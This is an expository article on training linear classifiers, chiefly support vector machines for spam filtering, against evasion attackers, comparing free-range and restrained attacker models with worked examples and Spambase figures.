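# Unrestricted and bounded attackers in the training of linear classifiers

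## Linear classifiers and the limits assumed on an attacker

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding the results and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold. Spam filters, fraud detectors and intrusion detectors have long used linear classifiers, which train quickly and handle thousands of features well. In these settings, some people want the classifier to fail. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages until they get past the filter, which then stops working on new mail.

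One response is to train the classifier on the assumption that an attacker will alter its inputs. The designer then has to decide how much the attacker can change them. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) modelled two attackers for the same kind of classifier: a "free-range" attacker, who can move features anywhere in their valid range, and a "restrained" one, who can move them only part of the way towards legitimate data. Assuming too weak an attacker lets attacks through, while assuming too strong an attacker produces a classifier they call "paranoid", which performs poorly when the real attacks are mild.

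### Scores, boundaries and losses

Take a spam filter that counts two words, "free" ($x_1$) and "meeting" ($x_2$). The score of a message is

$$w\cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b,$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant offset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$. A message with four uses of "free" and none of "meeting" scores 3; one with no "free" and two of "meeting" scores −2. The filter labels a message malicious (+1) if its score is zero or more and legitimate (−1) otherwise. The points that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, here the line $x_1 = 1 + 0.5x_2$ and with more features a flat surface called a hyperplane. The weights set the direction the boundary faces, and $b$ shifts it.

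Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples, and for that the designer needs a measure of how badly a given choice does. The hinge loss of an example with label $y$ is

$$[\,1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\,]_+,$$

where the bracket with a plus sign turns negative values into zero. The spam message that scores 3 has no loss. A spam message with two uses of "free" and one of "meeting" scores 0.5, so the filter labels it correctly, but it still has a loss of 0.5 because it lies too near the boundary. With one use of each word the score is −0.5, the label is wrong and the loss is 1.5. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, which makes the total hinge loss an upper bound on the number of mistakes.

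The support vector machine (SVM), in the standard form that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out, minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i [\,1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\,]_+ .$$

The first term favours small weights. The distance from the boundary to the points that score 1 or −1 is $1/\|w\|$, so small weights give a wide margin between the classes, and classifiers with wide margins tend to do better on new data. The constant $C$ sets how much margin the designer will give up to reduce the losses.

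If an attacker changes feature $j$ by $d$, the score changes by $w_j d$, whatever else is in the message. Deleting one "free" lowers the score by 1, and adding one "meeting" lowers it by 0.5. A spammer who knows the weights can therefore work out, without experimenting, that deleting "free" four times or adding "meeting" seven times will lower the message's score from 3 to below zero.

An attacker may object to some changes more than others. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave each feature a penalty $a_j$ per unit of change and showed that, when features vary continuously, the disguise with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio $|w_j|/a_j$. For example, if "free" and "meeting" have weights of equal size, but deleting "free" hurts a spammer three times as much through lost sales as adding "meeting" does through clutter, he keeps "free" and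 adds "meeting".

### What an attacker knows and what he can do

Attacks of this kind, usually called evasion, target the inputs that a trained classifier has to label. An attacker may instead corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. Poisoning needs different access and different defences, and this comparison covers only evasion.

The current reference for such distinctions is AI 100-2, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit", which specifies whether the attacker can set the labels of training examples. Evasion requires control of test data, which the taxonomy defines as the ability to add perturbations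 to test samples when the model is in use. The taxonomy treats knowledge as a separate dimension. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to his queries, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere between.

The category "control of test data" does not specify how much of an input the attacker can change, and unrestricted and bounded attackers differ in this respect. From here on, "attacker capability" will therefore refer more narrowly to the set of altered inputs that an attacker can produce from a given input.

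Early work shows why an attacker's knowledge should be distinguished from his capability. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and gains. The adversary knows everything about the classifier, but each feature he changes has a cost. He looks for the lowest-cost change that gets a message through, and leaves the message alone if that cost exceeds the message's value to him.

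Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the filter, so theirs can only send messages to a test account and observe which ones the filter blocks. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let the attacker try words from a list of 23,000. The median attack needed 23 word changes against the first filter and 10 against the second, and more than half the attacks came within 17% of the fewest changes possible. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against the first filter and 27.6% against the second in which the attacker found no word that mattered. The median number of queries was about 261,000 for the first filter and 119,000 for the second, but fell to about 25,000 and 10,000 when the list held only the 1,000 most common words. Despite the failed runs and the many queries, hiding the weights looks like weak protection for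 a linear filter. It seems safer to assume that the attacker knows the weights but is limited in what he can change.

The table shows four of several ways to set such limits, using the invented filter above and the spam message with four uses of "free" and none of "meeting". The assumed ranges are 0 to 5 uses of "free" and 0 to 10 of "meeting", and the average legitimate message is assumed to contain no uses of "free" and two of "meeting".

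| Limit on the attacker | Most damaging message ("free", "meeting") | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | (4, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Any feature, anywhere in its range | (0, 10) | −6 | 7 |
| Half way to the average legitimate message | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One feature only, anywhere in its range | (4, 10) | −2 | 3 |
| Every feature, by at most 1 | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |

The message and the filter are the same in every row, but the loss ranges from 0 to 7. Two of the limited attackers fail to get the message past the filter.

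Zhou and colleagues also limit the attacker to altering malicious examples, as Dalvi and colleagues had done, because a spammer cannot edit other people's mail. Without that limit, the attacker can raise losses on legitimate examples too. The average legitimate message scores −2 and has no loss, but an attacker who could change each of its counts by 1 would raise its score to −0.5 and its loss to 0.5.

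### Training against the worst permitted change

A designer who has settled on a capability can build it into training. Write $A(x)$ for the set of inputs that the attacker can produce from $x$, which always includes $x$ itself. The SVM problem becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max_{x'\in A(x_i)} [\,1 - y_i(w\cdot x' + b)\,]_+ .$$

For each candidate classifier, the attacker makes the most damaging change he can to each example, and the designer picks the classifier with the lowest total loss after these changes. If the attacker can alter only malicious examples, $A(x)$ for a legitimate example contains only $x$, so its loss is the ordinary one.

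The inner maximum is simpler than it looks. A malicious example has a higher loss the lower its score, so the most damaging change is the one that lowers the score most. Call that largest reduction $s_i(w)$. The worst-case hinge loss is then

$$[\,1 - (w\cdot x_i + b) + s_i(w)\,]_+ ,$$

and everything the designer has assumed about the attacker enters through $s_i(w)$. In the table it is 9 for the attacker with the full range, 2.5 for the one who goes half way, 5 for the one with a single feature and 1.5 for the one who makes small changes everywhere.

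Because $s_i$ depends on the weights, training can reduce it by putting less weight on features that the attacker can change a lot. Suppose the designer sets the weight on "meeting" to zero and keeps the other weights. The attacker with the full range can now lower the message's score only to −1, for a loss of 2 instead of 7. But the old filter gave a legitimate message with two uses of "free" and four of "meeting" a score of −1 and passed it, while the new one gives it a score of 1 and blocks it. The designer has gained protection by discarding evidence that was useful on legitimate mail, and how much he discards depends on the attacker he assumed.

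Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained SVMs in this way against the deletion of features. They had in mind failing sensors and dead pixels as well as spam words that drop out of use. Their imagined opponent sets up to $K$ features of each example to zero, in either class, and picks the ones whose removal does the most harm. The limit is necessary because an opponent who could delete every feature would leave nothing to classify. Training against this opponent means solving a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. They replaced the inner maximisation with its dual, a minimisation that has the same value, which gave a single quadratic program that standard software solves efficiently. Zhou and colleagues adopted this step for attackers who move features instead of deleting them.

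The minimax form builds in some pessimism, whatever the attacker's capability. The attacker chooses his change after the weights are fixed, which amounts to full knowledge. He also pushes each example as far as he is allowed, whereas the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues stops as soon as his message gets through. Enlarging $A(x)$ can raise the worst-case loss of a given classifier but never lower it. A designer who is unsure of the attacker and picks the larger set to be safe therefore trains the classifier against changes that may never occur.

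### Clean accuracy and attacked accuracy

Whether that caution helps depends on how the classifier is tested. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a classifier labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attack on the test data, and it means little unless the attack is specified. Vassilev and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so a reader who sees only one figure can miss a loss in the other.

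The spam experiments of Dalvi and colleagues show how much clean and attacked accuracy can differ. They used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Their standard filter was naive Bayes, a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from each word. With false alarms weighted ten times as heavily as missed spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones on unaltered mail, a clean accuracy of 96.7%. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, the filter missed all 481 spam messages. Its attacked accuracy was still 83.3% because most of the mail was legitimate, and a classifier that called every message legitimate would get 83.4%. When one class is much larger than the other, errors should also be counted separately for each class.

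The amount of spam that gets through depends on the attack as well as the filter. Limiting the spammer to swapping words for synonyms reduced the number of spam messages naive Bayes missed from 481 to 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best plan. When the spammer added words, it missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, for an accuracy under attack of 96.8%. They give no count for this filter on unaltered mail, but their formula suggests that it would do poorly. The filter calculates how likely spam is to arrive in a given form if the spammer follows his best plan. Under that plan, a spam message that he could have disguised but did not has a probability of zero, so the filter passes it as legitimate. The spammer could have disguised all 387 messages that naive Bayes caught on clean mail, since they all got through once he could add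 words. On unaltered mail the adversary-aware filter would therefore miss at least those 387, and its accuracy could not exceed 86.6%.

Minimax training avoids this failure because the attacker's options always include leaving the message unaltered. If a classifier catches a spam message after the worst permitted change, it also catches the original. The loss in clean accuracy then tends to come from misclassifying legitimate messages, such as the one with two uses of "free" and four of "meeting".

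## Attackers who may move a feature anywhere in its range

The free-range attacker of Zhou and colleagues can change every feature of a malicious example at once. His only limits are the smallest and largest values each feature can take. If feature $j$ has the value $x_j$ and a valid range from $x_j^{\min}$ to $x_j^{\max}$, he can add any $d_j$ with

$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_j)\ \le\ d_j\ \le\ C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_j).$$

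The constant $C_f$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the attacker can move each feature within its valid range. At 0 he can't change anything, and at 1 he can give every feature any valid value, like the attacker who brought the invented spam message down to a score of −6. He leaves legitimate examples unchanged.

The earlier message uses "free" four times and never uses "meeting". The range is 0 to 5 for "free" and 0 to 10 for "meeting". At $C_f=0.3$ the attacker can remove up to 1.2 uses of "free" and add up to 3 of "meeting". Real counts are whole numbers, but the model treats them as continuous.

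### The worst-case score

Zhou and colleagues leave the worst case as an optimisation problem inside the training problem, but an explicit solution follows from their constraint in a few lines.

Call the set of inputs whose features all lie in their valid ranges the box. The constraint amounts to $d = C_f(z-x)$ for some point $z$ in the box, so the altered example is

$$x + d = (1-C_f)\,x + C_f\,z .$$

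The attacker picks a point $z$ and moves the example a fraction $C_f$ of the way there. He wants the lowest score, so he picks the $z$ with the lowest $w\cdot z$. With $m(w)$ for that lowest value, the worst-case score is

$$(1-C_f)\,w\cdot x + C_f\,m(w) + b, \qquad m(w)=\sum_{w_j>0} w_j x_j^{\min}+\sum_{w_j<0} w_j x_j^{\max}.$$

The attacker's best $z$ is the corner of the box where every feature that counts as evidence of malice has its smallest value and every feature that counts as evidence of legitimacy has its largest. For the invented filter, with weights 1 and −0.5, this corner is a message with no "free" and ten uses of "meeting", and $m(w)=-5$. The spam message has a worst-case score of $3-9C_f$, so it gets past the filter once $C_f$ exceeds one third.

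The corner depends on the weights and not on the example, so the attacker moves every malicious example towards the same corner. This multiplies the distance between any two malicious examples by $1-C_f$. In the notation of the minimax problem, the largest reduction in score is $s_i(w)=C_f\,[\,w\cdot x_i-m(w)\,]$, which is greatest for the examples with the highest initial scores.

Zhou and colleagues write that this attacker needs to know only the valid range of each feature. From the ranges he knows which changes he can make, but to find the worst corner for the classifier he also needs the sign of each weight, though not its size. Anyone can guess some of these signs, for example that the word "free" counts against a message. Unlike the changes made by Lowd and Meek's spammer, his carry no penalty, so he pushes each feature as far as it will go in the direction that helps him.

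### Training as one quadratic program

Training has to search over weights whose signs nobody knows in advance. The damage $w\cdot d$ is a product of two unknowns, the designer's weights and the attacker's change, and standard solvers for convex problems cannot handle it directly. Zhou and colleagues remove the product with the duality step they took over from Globerson and Roweis. For fixed weights, finding the worst $d$ is a linear program, and its dual gives

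$$s_i(w)=\min_{\substack{u,v\ge 0\\ u-v=w}}\ C_f\sum_j\left[u_j\,(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})+v_j\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\right].$$

The dual splits each weight into a positive part $u_j$ and a negative part $v_j$. It multiplies the positive part by the room below the feature's current value and the negative part by the room above, then adds the products. For the spam message at $C_f=1$, the natural split is $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,0.5)$, which gives $1\times4+0.5\times10=9$, the damage found before. The split $u=(2,0)$ and $v=(1,0.5)$ represents the same weights but gives 14. No split gives less than the true damage, so the designer can use the solver to find the smallest total.

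This minimisation then merges with the one over the weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,b,\xi,s,u,v}\quad & \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i \xi_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \xi_i\ge 0,\qquad \xi_i\ \ge\ 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+s_i,\\
& s_i\ \ge\ C_f\sum_j\left[u_{ij}(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})+v_{ij}(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\right],\\
& u_i-v_i=\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w,\qquad u_i,v_i\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the worst-case hinge loss of example $i$. The factor $\tfrac12(1+y_i)$ equals 1 for malicious examples and 0 for legitimate ones, so the solver can set $s_i$ to zero for legitimate mail. The objective is quadratic and convex and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Zhou and colleagues solved the problem with CVX, a general-purpose package for convex programs.

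Their program gives every example its own $u_i$ and $v_i$. They tested it on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and trained on about 230 messages at a time, which adds roughly 26,000 variables. The closed form suggests that a single pair $u,v$ with 114 entries in total would be enough, because the best split of the weights is the same for every malicious message.

Similar closed forms exist for other kinds of limit. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) derives one for changes whose norm stays below a bound. It is again enough to find the worst score and then apply the hinge.

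### The constant classifier at full range

When $C_f=1$, the program always has the same useless solution, a classifier with zero weights. Zhou and colleagues do not prove this, but the proof is short.

Suppose a classifier has weights $w$ and offset $b$. Every malicious example can reach the worst corner of the box, so they all have the same worst-case score, $M=m(w)+b$. Legitimate examples also lie in the box, so they score at least $M$. Replacing the weights with zeros and the offset with $M$ gives every input the score $M$. Each malicious example keeps its worst-case loss of $[1-M]_+$, and each legitimate example, whose loss was at least $[1+M]_+$, now has exactly that loss. The total loss does not rise and the penalty $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ drops to zero, so any classifier with non-zero weights has a higher training objective than some constant classifier.

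The constant classifier gives every example the label of the larger class. The best offset is −1 when most examples are legitimate, so the classifier lets everything through, and +1 when most are malicious, so it blocks everything.

The optimisation correctly finds no linear rule on these features that separates malicious from legitimate messages, because the designer's assumption about the attacker rules one out. An attacker who can move the features anywhere in their range can make a malicious message look at least as legitimate as any real legitimate message.

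### When a feature stops helping

Below $C_f=1$ the features drop out at different points. A rough guide, again not in the paper, comes from the averages of the two classes. Let feature $j$ have the mean $\mu_j$ in malicious examples and a lower mean $t_j$ in legitimate ones, so that a high value is evidence of malice. The attacker pushes it towards $x_j^{\min}$, and the malicious mean falls to $(1-C_f)\mu_j+C_f x_j^{\min}$. It reaches the legitimate mean when

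$$C_f=\frac{\mu_j-t_j}{\mu_j-x_j^{\min}} .$$

Beyond this value, a positive weight does more harm than good on average. A negative weight doesn't help either, because the attacker would then push the feature up, further above the legitimate mean. If the legitimate mean is higher, the limit is $(t_j-\mu_j)/(x_j^{\max}-\mu_j)$. In both cases the numerator is the gap between the class means and the denominator is how far the attacker can move the feature on average, so features with wide ranges and small gaps are the first to be dropped.

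Suppose the average spam message in the two-word example uses "free" three times and never uses "meeting", while the average legitimate message uses "meeting" twice and never uses "free". The limit for "meeting" is $2/10=0.2$. The limit for "free" is $3/3=1$, because the attacker has to delete every use to match the average legitimate message. As $C_f$ rises, training gives less and less credit for "meeting", and the boundary turns from the slanted line $x_1=1+0.5x_2$ into a fixed maximum number of uses of "free".

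For a single feature among many, the condition is only approximate. Features that vary together can support each other, and the hinge loss depends on more than averages. But it does settle when the last feature goes. The hinge loss of an example is never less than 1 minus $y$ times its score. Adding the average worst-case loss of the malicious class to the average loss of the legitimate class therefore gives at least

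$$2-\sum_j w_j(\mu_j'-t_j),$$

where $\mu_j'$ is the malicious mean after the attacker has pushed feature $j$ in the direction that the sign of $w_j$ invites. Once every feature is past its limit, no term $w_j(\mu_j'-t_j)$ is positive, and the two averages add up to at least 2. The total loss is then at least twice the number of examples in the smaller class, which a constant classifier already achieves with no penalty. So the weights vanish once $C_f$ reaches the highest limit of any feature, and that can be well below 1. With classes of equal size they vanish exactly there, since a small weight on a feature that still has a gap would reduce the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. With unequal classes it can happen sooner.

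This fits a pattern in the results of Zhou and colleagues. On three of their four data sets, accuracy at high $C_f$ stops varying with attack strength, as it would for a classifier that ignores its input.

### A single feature, worked through

Clean accuracy falls long before the weights reach zero. Suppose one feature ranges from 0 to 1 and is normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 0.1. The legitimate mean is 0.2 and the malicious mean is 0.8. The classifier flags everything above a threshold halfway between the legitimate mean and what the malicious mean becomes after the worst attack. The midpoint is a simplification, because an SVM would not put the threshold exactly there.

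At $C_f=0.3$ the attacker can lower the malicious mean to $0.7\times0.8=0.56$, and the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.38. The new threshold is 1.8 standard deviations above the legitimate mean, so it misclassifies 3.6% of legitimate examples and almost no unaltered malicious ones. The balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, is therefore about 1.8% on clean data. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $C_f$. Its last two columns give the balanced error when the attacker pushes every malicious example as far as that $C_f$ allows.

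| $C_f$ | Threshold | Legitimate examples flagged | Balanced error, clean | Balanced error, attacked | Attacked, threshold left at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 15.9% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 48.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50.1% |

Preparing for the attack helps at 0.3 and helps more at 0.5, where the unprepared classifier misses almost every malicious example. At 0.75, the limit $(0.8-0.2)/0.8$ from the formula above, the means are equal and preparing no longer helps. By that point, an SVM trained on equal classes would give the feature no weight.

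Preparing for the wrong attack can greatly increase the error. A designer who assumes an attack of strength 0.5 and faces none has a balanced error of 7.9%, when it could have been 0.1%. If the real attack has a strength of 0.3, his error is still 7.9%, compared with 2.0% for a designer who guessed correctly. This is only slightly better than the 9.9% of a designer who did nothing.

Using the midpoint as the threshold makes these losses look somewhat worse than they need to be. The attack reduces the spread of the malicious class as well as moving it, so a sensible threshold would be closer to that class. A threshold the same number of standard deviations from each class would be about 0.41 at $C_f=0.3$ and 0.33 at $C_f=0.5$, with balanced clean errors of 0.9% and 4.6%, and the direction of the change would be the same.

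In *Adversarial Data Mining*, a survey of their own work, Kantarcioglu and Xi show the same movement on artificial data with two features. On unaltered data, the standard SVM missed a few malicious points and labelled most legitimate ones correctly, while the SVM trained against a free-range attacker caught most malicious points and flagged a few legitimate ones. After an attack, the standard SVM missed many malicious points, while the SVM trained against the attacker still caught most of them. They advise putting the boundary close to the legitimate class, but not so close that it causes too many false alarms.

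Spam filters need to avoid false positives. *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), the documentation of Spambase, calls them "very undesirable", and training against an attacker who may move a feature anywhere in its range produces them.

### The choice of range

A value of $C_f$ can be interpreted only together with the feature ranges, which someone has to choose. Zhou and colleagues assume that every feature is bounded and suggest, for normally distributed data, using the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, which cut off the lowest and highest 1% of the data. In the one-feature example with classes of equal size, these quantiles are very close to 0 and 1, so the example follows their suggestion. If the lower end were −1, the means would meet at $C_f=0.33$ instead of 0.75, and at $C_f=0.3$ the threshold would be 0.23 and the balanced clean error 19% instead of 1.8%.

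Word frequencies make the problem worse, because a few messages have extreme values. Most Spambase features record the percentage of a message's words that are a given word. Hopkins and colleagues, one of whom was named George, collected the legitimate mail from work and personal files at Hewlett-Packard, so "george" is one of the best signs that a message is not spam. It makes up 0.77% of the words in a message on average, but as much as 33.33%. The table applies the limits derived above to eight words, using their full ranges, which all start at zero.

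| Word | Mean in spam (%) | Mean in legitimate mail (%) | Largest value (%) | $C_f$ at which the means meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove | 0.28 | 0.01 | 7.27 | 0.96 |
| free | 0.52 | 0.07 | 20.00 | 0.87 |
| your | 1.38 | 0.44 | 11.11 | 0.68 |
| you | 2.26 | 1.27 | 18.75 | 0.44 |
| hp | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20.83 | 0.04 |
| george | 0.00 | 1.27 | 33.33 | 0.04 |
| re | 0.13 | 0.42 | 21.42 | 0.01 |
| edu | 0.01 | 0.29 | 22.05 | 0.01 |

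Words that indicate spam can only fall to zero, and most legitimate messages are near zero already, so these words stay useful up to high values of $C_f$. Words that indicate legitimate mail have much more room to rise, and 4% of that room is enough for an attacker to match the legitimate average. The limits are approximate because the means are rounded and the distributions are very skewed. But they suggest that even mild free-range training on the full ranges leaves a filter that relies on signs of spam and gives almost no weight to signs of legitimacy, such as those in a colleague's email to George about a free lunch.

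That may be no loss for some purposes. Hopkins and colleagues advise anyone building a general spam filter to hide such personal words from it or to collect a much wider range of legitimate mail. But for a personal filter these words are good evidence, and a spammer may not know which ones to use.

The full ranges also allow messages that cannot exist. If a filter treats "george", "hp", "hpl", "re" and "edu" all as signs of legitimate mail, the worst corner has each of them at its maximum, and together they make up 114% of the words in the message. This can happen because the box limits each feature separately and doesn't require the shares to add up to at most 100%. Even at $C_f=0.3$ the attacker could fill about a third of a message with these five words, which leaves less room for his advertisement. Kantarcioglu and Xi make a similar point about data theft. An intruder can avoid detection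 by slowing his download of stolen files, but if he slows it to zero he gets no files. The free-range model doesn't account for such losses to the attacker.

Cutting off the extremes helps. If the designer set the top of the range for "george" at 8.6%, the 0.99 quantile of a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the limit would rise from 0.04 to about 0.15. But if fewer than 1% of messages contain a word, its 0.99 quantile is zero, so the modelled attacker cannot add the word at all, although a real one could easily type it.

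Examples outside the chosen range also cause a problem. Suppose "george" makes up 10% of a spam message and the range stops at 8.6%. Both bounds in the constraint are then negative, so the attacker must remove some of the word even though he would like to keep it. Because he can't leave the message unchanged, a filter that catches the worst altered message is no longer guaranteed to catch the original. Clipping the data to the range before training would avoid this.

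Since the ranges are partly a matter of judgement, $C_f$ has to be too. Zhou and colleagues advise keeping it at 0.3 or below. They would start from a value that works against attacks that domain experts consider plausible, and raise it until just before performance deteriorates. They also point out that $C_f$ can differ between features. With a separate value for each feature, the worst-case score becomes

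$$b+\sum_j\left[(1-C_{f,j})\,w_jx_j+C_{f,j}\,\min(w_jx_j^{\min},\,w_jx_j^{\max})\right],$$

and a feature with $C_{f,j}=0$ keeps all its evidence. This seems the better use of the model where a designer knows something about the attacker. He could give "free" a high value and "george" a low one, on the grounds that any spammer can avoid the first but few will think of adding the second.

### Comparison with interval data

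Training against a box of possible inputs is older than the free-range model. *Robust Classification with Interval Data* (El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis, 2003) assumes that each training example lies somewhere in a given hyper-rectangle and minimises the worst-case loss over these rectangles, according to Zhou and colleagues' summary. Such a rectangle can describe a measurement with a known margin of error.

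The free-range constraint also confines each malicious example to a rectangle, whose width in feature $j$ is $C_f(x_j^{\max}-x_j^{\min})$ for every example. The rectangle is centred at $(1-C_f)x+C_f\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the midpoint of the box, whereas an ordinary error margin is usually centred on the measured value. An example near the top of a feature's range therefore has much more room below it than above.

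In the one-feature example, $C_f=0.3$ gives an interval of width 0.3. If the interval were centred on each malicious example, the attacker could lower the malicious mean only to 0.65 instead of 0.56, because half the interval would lie above the example, and raising the feature does not help him. The midpoint threshold would be 0.425 and the balanced clean error 0.6%. The malicious class would also keep its spread, since every example would move by the same amount. If the legitimate examples had the same margin of error, their mean could rise to 0.35 while the malicious mean fell to 0.65, and the threshold would stay at 0.5. The threshold shifts towards the legitimate class because only the malicious examples are assumed to move.

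For measurement error, even a rectangle may be too cautious, because the features are unlikely to all be wrong by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction. Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues (2010), in *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization*, required only that the classifier label uncertain examples correctly with high probability. This problem is intractable in its original form. It also assumes that the errors are random, whereas an attacker who knows the signs of the weights will deliberately choose the worst corner of the rectangle, however unlikely it would be by chance.

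## Attackers who move part of the way towards legitimate data

At $C_f=0.3$, a free-range attacker can make "george" 10% of the words in his spam, although it makes up only 1.27% of the words in the average legitimate Spambase message. The restrained attacker of Zhou and colleagues instead chooses a target, such as a typical legitimate message, and moves each feature of his own message part of the way towards it, so he never overshoots the target.

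The attacker stops short of fully imitating legitimate data because disguise reduces what he gains from the attack. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a thief with a stolen credit card who spends only as much as an ordinary customer would. His purchases look legitimate, but he gives up some of his profit. Similarly, a spammer who removes his whole sales pitch gets a message through that sells nothing. Kantarcioglu and Xi add that an attack altered until it resembles legitimate data does little harm, so a designer can tolerate missing a few such attacks.

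### The allowed fraction

If feature $j$ has the value $x_j$ and the target has the value $t_j$, the attacker can add any $d_j$ with

$$0\ \le\ (t_j-x_j)\,d_j\ \le\ \varphi_j\,(t_j-x_j)^2,\qquad \varphi_j=C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|t_j-x_j|}{|x_j|+|t_j|}\right).$$

The left-hand inequality means that the attacker can only move towards the target. The right-hand one limits him to a fraction $\varphi_j$ of the distance, called the allowed fraction. Both constants lie between 0 and 1, so the allowed fraction does too, and he can never go past the target.

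The ratio in the formula is the distance between the two values divided by their combined size. It is close to 0 when the values are nearly equal, and it is 1 when one of them is zero or they have opposite signs. $C_\delta$ sets how strongly this ratio limits the attacker. When $C_\delta$ is 0, he can move all the way to the target from any distance, and when it is 1, the limit is strictest. A larger $C_\delta$ therefore means a weaker attacker, whereas a larger $C_f$ means a stronger one.

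$C_\xi$ scales the whole fraction down. Zhou and colleagues added it because even $C_\delta=1$ allows more movement than an attacker needs when the two classes lie close together. They advise varying one constant and leaving the other at 1.

In the invented example, the spam message never uses "meeting" and the average legitimate message never uses "free". Each feature is zero in one of the two messages, so the ratio is 1 and the allowed fraction is $C_\xi(1-C_\delta)$. With $C_\xi=1$ and $C_\delta=0.5$, the attacker can move the spam message half way to the average legitimate message, which lowers the score from 3 to 0.5. With $C_\delta=1$, he can't change the message at all.

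Ideally, the attacker would choose the best target for each message, but that takes a lot of knowledge about the data and sometimes about the classifier. Zhou and colleagues think it more realistic that he uses an estimate of the average legitimate example (the centroid), a legitimate example he has seen, or an artificial example that resembles legitimate ones. They trained their classifiers with the centroid as the target and report similar results with randomly chosen legitimate examples.

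### The worst-case score and the training program

If the attacker moves feature $j$ a share $\lambda_j$ of the way to the target, the score falls by $\lambda_j w_j(x_j-t_j)$. When $w_j(x_j-t_j)$ is positive, he goes as far as he can. When it is negative, moving towards the target would raise the score, so he leaves the feature alone. The largest reduction in the score of example $i$ is therefore

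$$s_i(w)=\sum_j \varphi_{ij}\,\max\bigl(0,\ w_j(x_{ij}-t_{ij})\bigr).$$

For the invented message, "free" contributes 4 to the sum and "meeting" contributes 1. Half of 5 is 2.5, the reduction found above.

The allowed fractions depend on the data and the two constants but not on the weights, so the designer can calculate them before training. Splitting the weights into positive and negative parts, as for the free-range attacker, again gives a convex quadratic program:

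$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,b,\xi,s,u,v}\quad & \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \xi_i\ge0,\qquad \xi_i\ge 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+s_i,\\
& s_i\ge \tfrac12(1+y_i)\sum_j\varphi_{ij}\left(u_j\,[x_{ij}-t_{ij}]_+ + v_j\,[t_{ij}-x_{ij}]_+\right),\\
& u-v=w,\qquad u,v\ge0 .
\end{aligned}$$

Zhou and colleagues print a different version, with separate $u_i$ and $v_i$ for each example and the constraint

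$$(-u_{ij}+v_{ij})(t_{ij}-x_{ij})=\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w_j .$$

This goes wrong if a malicious example has exactly the target's value for some feature. The left side is then zero, which forces $w_j$ to be zero for the whole classifier. This happens because the limit on $d_j$ becomes $0\le0\le0$, which allows the attacker to make any change. The paper also states that $|d_j|$ must not exceed $|t_j-x_j|$, which would prevent this, but the program omits that condition.

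Exact ties should be rare when the target is the centroid. But if the target is another email, most words are missing from both messages, so a literal implementation would discard almost every feature. The similar results with such targets suggest that the code handled ties in some other way. In the program above, a tie contributes nothing to $s_i$.

### Why the weights survive

Training against a strong free-range attacker ends in the constant classifier because he can push every feature past the legitimate mean. The restrained attacker can't do this to a message at the malicious mean $\mu$ when his target is the legitimate mean $t$. A feature whose weight has the right sign contributes $w_j(\mu_j-t_j)>0$ to the gap between the two scores. After the attack it still contributes

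$$(1-\varphi_j)\,w_j(\mu_j-t_j),$$

which is positive as long as the allowed fraction is below 1.

In Spambase, a free-range attacker at $C_f=0.04$ made the word "george" useless to the filter. With $C_\xi=1$ and $C_\delta=0.5$, a restrained attacker whose spam doesn't contain the word can raise its frequency only to half the legitimate average, about 0.6% of the message, which leaves half the gap between the class means. The same calculation at the class means leaves 38% of the gap for "free" and 14% for "you". Under the restrained model, a filter can therefore keep using signs of legitimate mail.

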